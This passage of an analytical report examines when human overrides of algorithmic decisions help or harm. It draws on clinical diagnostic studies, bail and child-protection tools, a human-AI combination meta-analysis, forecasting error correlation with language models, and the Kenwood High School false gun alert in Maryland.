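This is an extrapolation, because the participants in the forecasting experiments predicted quantities rather than making yes-or-no decisions. A small unnecessary adjustment to a sales forecast always makes it a little less accurate. A small unnecessary adjustment to a probability changes a yes-or-no decision only if it moves the probability across the cut-off, in which case the decision is wrong.

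The method of screening overrides is harder to transfer. Zalando's forecasts could favour a manager's price because safety limits had kept the algorithm from choosing it. A detector that gives its most likely answer has no such limits, so every override looks like a mistake when judged by the detector's own scores. If a company allowed overrides of alerts at 60% confidence and blocked those at 95%, it would prevent many harmful overrides. It would also prevent the employee who had seen the kettle from overriding the alert, because the detector's score doesn't include what she saw.

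The car parts rule avoids this problem because it depends on how much relevant data the tool has. A company could likewise allow more overrides for kinds of room that were rare in a smoke detector's training data, even when the detector's confidence is high. Inconsistencies in a tool's output may also help people decide when to override it. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found that people and algorithms did better together than either did alone. The benefit was greater when people used such inconsistencies to decide when to override the algorithm.

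## When overriding helps: the cases compared

When buyers at an American car parts retailer overruled its stock tool, profits rose on new products and fell on established ones. Judges, doctors and social workers have also had mixed results from overrides. The table compares these cases and adds a school gun detector in Maryland, where armed police responded to a false alert that staff had cancelled.

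| Case | What the system stated | Was its calibration known? | What it lacked | Who could override it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Risk of death | Yes for patients in hospital, no for patients at home | Asthma patients' risk without intensive care | Doctors | None, because the researchers kept the neural networks away from patients |
| Image classifiers | Probability of a category | Yes, but it often got worse on unfamiliar images | Anything outside the picture | Nobody in the tests | None |
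| Language models | A percentage | Yes on some tasks, and often far too high | Varied by task | The user | None |
| Facial recognition in Reno | "100% match" | No | Driving licence, height | Guards and police | One wrongful arrest |
| Bail | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation | The scores weren't probabilities | Details of the charge, mental health warnings | Judges | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
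| Child protection, Allegheny | Score from 1 to 20 | Faulty scores | The allegation, some earlier reports | Call workers | Workers often investigated families whose scores were too low; nobody measured harm |
| Child protection, Colorado | Score from 1 to 20 | Yes for removal from home | The allegation | Teams of social workers | 21% fewer injury admissions when teams could see the score (p = 0.07) |
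| Chest X-rays | Probability of a condition | Its ranking was known (AUROC 0.85) | Clinical history | Radiologists | No average gain from seeing the probability |
| Prices and stock | A price or recommendation | No confidence score to check | Trends, suppliers' tips | Managers and buyers | A loss or no clear effect overall, with gains on some products |
| School gun detector | 90%, according to a lawsuit | No | What the student was really holding | School safety staff | A correct cancellation that failed to stop the police |

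The image classifiers and language models had the most thorough calibration tests, but nobody measured human overrides of them. In the cases with the best evidence on overrides, people mostly saw a rank, a price or a recommendation instead of a probability. These cases are therefore better evidence of when people correct a system well than of whether a calibrated score helps them do it.

### Counting the two kinds of override

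Suppose a smoke detection system and an employee separately judge whether each of 100 pictures shows a fire.

| | Employee right | Employee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 65 | 15 |
| System wrong | 10 | 10 |

The system is right 80 times and the employee 75 times. The employee then sees the system's answers and makes the final decisions. Suppose she keeps every answer they both gave. She then makes 65 right decisions on the 75 pictures where they agree, and her total depends only on what she decides for the other 25.

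If she follows the system on all 25, she gets 15 of them right, for a total of 80. Each corrective override adds one right decision to that total and each harmful override removes one, so

right decisions = 80 + corrective overrides − harmful overrides

The employee and the system together beat the system alone only if corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones. If they do, the pair makes more right decisions than the system's 80, and so also beats the employee's 75. Campagner and colleagues prove that the same holds for any numbers, as long as the system is more accurate than the employee.

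Overriding at random would fail this test. If the employee tossed a coin for each of the 25 disagreements, she would make 5 corrective overrides and 7.5 harmful ones on average, and the total would drop to 77.5. Overriding would be harmful in 15 of the disagreements and corrective in only 10, so by the likelihood-ratio rule, applied to the whole set of decisions, she has to stick to her own answer more than 1.5 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong to raise the total.

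If the employee is more accurate than the system, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the system leads her to abandon more wrong answers than right ones.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven earlier studies. In each, doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw the system's answer and then made a final decision. Most studies of real workplaces don't record the person's first opinion, so nobody can count overrides in those studies this way.

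| Task | Doctors alone | System alone | Final decision | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
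| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The final decisions beat both the doctors and the system in the last three studies. In the other four, harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones, although the final decisions in the inflammation study fell short of the system's by only 21 out of 4,480, which could easily be chance.

In all three studies where overriding helped, the doctors were already more accurate than the system, though by only 3 decisions out of 288 for the spinal X-rays. None of the seven studies shows doctors improving on a system that was more accurate than they were.

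Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest a different problem. The doctors with the stronger systems were not especially quick to give in. When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, doctors in the four unsuccessful studies kept their own answer 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 64% to 90% in the successful studies.

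The radiologists reading knee scans rarely changed their answer when the system disagreed, whether or not they were right. They kept a correct answer 91% of the time when the system was wrong, and an incorrect answer 84% of the time when the system was right. For corrective overrides to outnumber harmful ones, the first rate had to be more than 1.27 times the second, but it was only 1.08 times as high. For colorectal lesions, the two rates were 64% and 23%.

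Some of the success may have little to do with the system. On ulcerative colitis, the doctors' final decisions had 70 more right answers than their first opinions. Of that gain, 37 answers came from pictures on which the doctor and the system had agreed, where the doctors corrected 52 shared mistakes and abandoned 15 shared right answers. A second look at the picture might have produced this part of the gain by itself. Without those cases, the gain was 33 answers out of 4,336, or less than one percentage point.

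The doctors in the spinal X-ray study also broke the rule that people should leave agreed answers alone. Where they initially agreed with the system, they abandoned 16 right answers and corrected 10 mistakes, a net loss of 6. To still beat the system, they needed at least 7 more corrective overrides than harmful ones, and they made 36 more. This is the most impressive of the seven results but also the least certain, because the paper describes seven orthopaedic doctors and 12 X-rays, which would give 84 decisions, but reports 288.

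The spinal X-ray and colorectal lesion studies used real systems, and the other five used simulated ones. A simulated system's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's, so the exact counts may not carry over to a hospital.

### The average over 106 experiments

A much larger review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar pattern. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

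People and the AI together tended to be more accurate than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

The clinical studies suggest this happens because someone who has already formed an opinion usually moves only part of the way towards the system's. In all four unsuccessful studies, the accuracy of the final decisions was between the doctors' and the system's. Moving only part of the way is a mistake if the system is better, but a person who is better than the system can keep most of her own right answers and still pick up a few corrections. Who makes the final decision may therefore matter as much as how accurate each party is, though the experiments weren't designed to test this.

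The kind of task mattered too. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision tasks and significantly better results in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or a picture. MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work, also lists creative tasks among the most promising uses. This difference can't explain why overrides helped with new car parts and did harm in bail hearings, because both involve decisions.

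The search ended in June 2023, so the average is weak evidence about newer systems. As systems improve, they will more often outperform people working alone, and combinations did badly in those cases. The average also covers very different experiments, so a particular way of combining people and AI could still work well.

### Errors in opposite directions

A person often has to use an AI without knowing how good it is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (July 2026), Byun and Wilder asked when this is safe. They looked for a rule that never makes the person's forecasts worse on average, for any AI quality she considers possible, and sometimes makes them better.

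Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. The rule is

new forecast = her own forecast + b × (the AI's forecast − the one she would expect from it, given her own)

where b is a small positive number. Suppose a shopkeeper predicts sales of 100 units, and the AI usually says about 100 when she does. This time it says 130. If b is 0.2, she should raise her forecast to 106.

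The direction of the AI's errors matters because a forecaster can't see her own. Suppose her estimate of 100 is too high. If the AI's errors tend to run opposite to hers, its forecast will tend to be lower than she expects and move her towards the truth. If the AI shares her errors, its forecast will tend to be too high as well and support her mistake.

Shared errors don't make the AI useless, but they make it harder to use safely. Byun and Wilder show that a safe rule of this kind then exists only if

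shared error < minimum link between the AI and the truth × share of the variation in her forecasts that is error

The first two quantities are covariances, which measure how strongly two things vary together. Suppose the minimum link is 0.5. If 20% of the variation in her forecasts is error, the shared error must be below 0.1, but if 60% is error, the shared error can be as high as 0.3. A poor forecaster can therefore rely on the AI more safely than a good one. Byun and Wilder regard this as a step towards automation rather than complementarity.

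None of this applies if she knows how the AI's forecasts relate to her own and to the truth. She can then benefit from any information the AI adds, even if they make many of the same errors. One way to learn how the forecasts relate is to record both sets and check them against the outcomes.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from 2025. The correlation between the errors was 0.963 on a benchmark of questions about future events, with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, because good forecasters all miss in the same direction when something surprising happens. But the high correlation on future events suggests that the model could do little to correct the forecasters' mistakes.

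Telling the models to reason differently from people rarely helped. In 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, the correlation became negative only once, falling to −0.338 when the researchers told a model to be contrarian about the survey experiments. In that case, combining the forecasts by the safe rule reduced the mean squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. An AI can therefore become a better adviser even as its own forecasts get worse, as this model's did.

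This research compares a person working with a system to the person alone, so it doesn't show when people can improve on a system that performs better than they do. But it helps explain why, in Reno, the driving licence was a better check on the face match than the officer's own comparison of the photographs.

### A cancelled alert and an armed response

A correct override helps only if it reaches the people who act on the alert. On 20 October 2025, a student, Taki Allen, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school used Omnilert software to search its camera images for guns, and the software flagged Allen. Police later handcuffed and searched four teenagers at gunpoint, according to the teenagers' lawsuit.

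The lawsuit says the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports. Omnilert's own staff looked at the alert and passed it on. A timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows what happened next:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two school safety managers and a police representative looked at it and cancelled it.
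- 7:17 p.m.: the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The reviewers correctly overrode the alert within two minutes. Under the school system's rules, they were responsible for deciding whether to call the police, and other staff received alerts and cancellations only for their information. But the principal could still call an officer, and according to the lawsuit, she sent him a screenshot of the original alert without having acknowledged the cancellation.

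Matthews reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found that the system's design could contribute to such mistakes, because someone who enlarged the picture or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation. The inspector general also found that school procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as possible live threats, and recommended changing the notifications and providing more training.

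The software had raised the false alert in reaction to a combination of Allen's hand movements, the position of the crisp packet and the way it reflected light. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general found no bias in the way the system flagged Allen, but a finding about one alert doesn't show whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups of students than with others.

The inspector general's figures are a better starting point than the 90%. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required a call.

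The 90% score may still have been well calibrated. Some alerts involved replica guns or other objects worth checking, and the published figures don't show how often alerts with that score were right. But a person deciding whether to send armed officers needs to know how likely it is that an alert requires them. For a typical alert, before anyone looked at the picture, that chance was below 1%.

A school might still want to respond at such low odds, because people could die if it missed a real gun. By the earlier formula, sending police to every alert would make sense if a missed gun were more than about 99 times as bad as a needless armed response. But the reviewers could do better by looking at the pictures first, which took two minutes and greatly changed the odds.

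Three officials had to make the right decision, but because of the way the alert spread, one other person could undo it. Suppose ten members of staff receive every alert, and each has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them calls is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the person who answers the call checks the alert's status and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance that one goes uncaught is about 2%.

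*Omnilert*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that cancellations should appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers should verify an alert before sending anyone, and that officers should know when a call began with an AI alert. It would also require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone reversed a cancellation. A principal who had seen a real gun would then have to wait for their agreement, so this last rule would need an exception for new evidence.

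The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for*, quotes their claim that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students want damages and a ban on the system until the county has adequate procedures. Omnilert has said its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for review. No court has yet decided who is liable.

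A similar problem arose in Reno, where one guard accepted Jason Killinger's licence but others still handcuffed him. In both cases, somebody made the right decision early but had no effective way to make others follow it. A researcher counting overrides in Omnilert's records would count Kenwood as a success, because the system shows a cancelled alert and no further action. The count has to be based on what finally happened to the students.

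Human review of alerts also can't catch the cases a detector misses, so those need a separate check. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Nashville's Antioch High School, which also used Omnilert's software. The system was running but gave no alert before the shooting, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Omnilert has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. A survivor sued the company in May 2026.

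### Different comparisons give different answers

The cases disagree partly because researchers compared different things. The bail study compared judges with the algorithm alone, and the judges did worse. The Colorado trial's main comparison was between social workers who could see a score and others who couldn't, and the score seemed to help. The same people could do worse than an algorithm alone and still do better with its score than without it.

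In all seven clinical studies, the doctors' final decisions were more accurate than their first opinions, so a hospital that compared doctors with and without the system would have called all seven a success, but one that compared the final decisions with the system alone would have called four of them a failure. The bail study can't show whether judges would also have done worse without the algorithm's advice. In Colorado, the comparison with the algorithm alone was inconclusive.

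An override can look harmful if it served an aim that nobody measured. This is a bigger concern for the two-week pricing experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando than for the bail study, which tested several possible aims.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should judge a prediction by its effect on decisions and outcomes, not by its accuracy alone. It cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a programme that used data to advise students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In another trial, caseworkers could see which job programme would probably help each client most, but they largely ignored the advice, so it could do little to change outcomes, however accurate it was.

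They also stress that the alternative to an algorithm is seldom a perfect decision and may be a judge's own discretion or a fixed list of priorities. An override that looks worse than the algorithm's decision may still be part of a process that works better than the one it replaced.

### Extra information, and knowing when it matters

The most obvious explanation for good overrides is that the person has information the system lacks. This fits the car parts buyers, who could ask suppliers about new products, and the child protection workers, who had heard the allegation. It also fits the case of Killinger's licence, which the face matching software couldn't read.

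Extra information isn't enough to make human overrides helpful. Bail judges saw facts that the algorithm didn't use, and most still did worse than the algorithm. The experts in Grove and Meehl's review usually had extra information too, and they were seldom clearly more accurate than the formula.

People don't always need information beyond the tool's intended inputs to improve on its decisions. Allegheny's workers may have succeeded partly because they used records that the tool was also meant to use but had misread.

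General skill explains some of the remaining differences. The better bail judges stayed better over time, and trained facial examiners made far fewer mistakes than passport officers. But people who are good at a task don't always know when the system is wrong. Radiologists who were more accurate without the algorithm didn't reliably gain more from it. The doctors who judged ulcerative colitis were more accurate than their system, yet when it disagreed with them, they kept their wrong answers almost as often (66%) as their right ones (78%).

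The best evidence that this second ability can improve comes from forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people did better once they knew which inputs the algorithm used. But those were online tasks with invented products, and nobody has shown a similar gain among judges or radiologists.

### Feedback and blame

Feedback doesn't consistently explain why some people override well in these cases. A bail judge never learns which of the people she detained would have behaved. Allegheny's call workers didn't find out what happened to the families either, but they still investigated many high-risk families with faulty low scores. The car parts buyers could see which products sold, yet their overrides lost money on established products, which had the most sales history to learn from.

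More experienced bail judges have had more of whatever feedback their job provides, but they were no better than the others. In Dargnies's hiring experiment, telling managers how well they had chosen made more of them hand the decision to an algorithm. That may be sensible, but it doesn't show that feedback improves the overrides people still make.

There is better evidence that fear of blame explains some bad overrides. In the weeks before an election, judges followed more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and weaker judges released fewer people after an unrelated violent crime. A principal who sees a picture of a possible gun is in a similar position, because people would blame her far more for ignoring a real gun than for making a needless call. Nobody has shown that fear of blame influenced the call at Kenwood.

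Fear of blame can't be the main reason for the bail judges' poor results, however. It should push them towards detention, but they overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Most of the weaker judges' additional errors also came from treating similar defendants differently, which wouldn't protect them from criticism.
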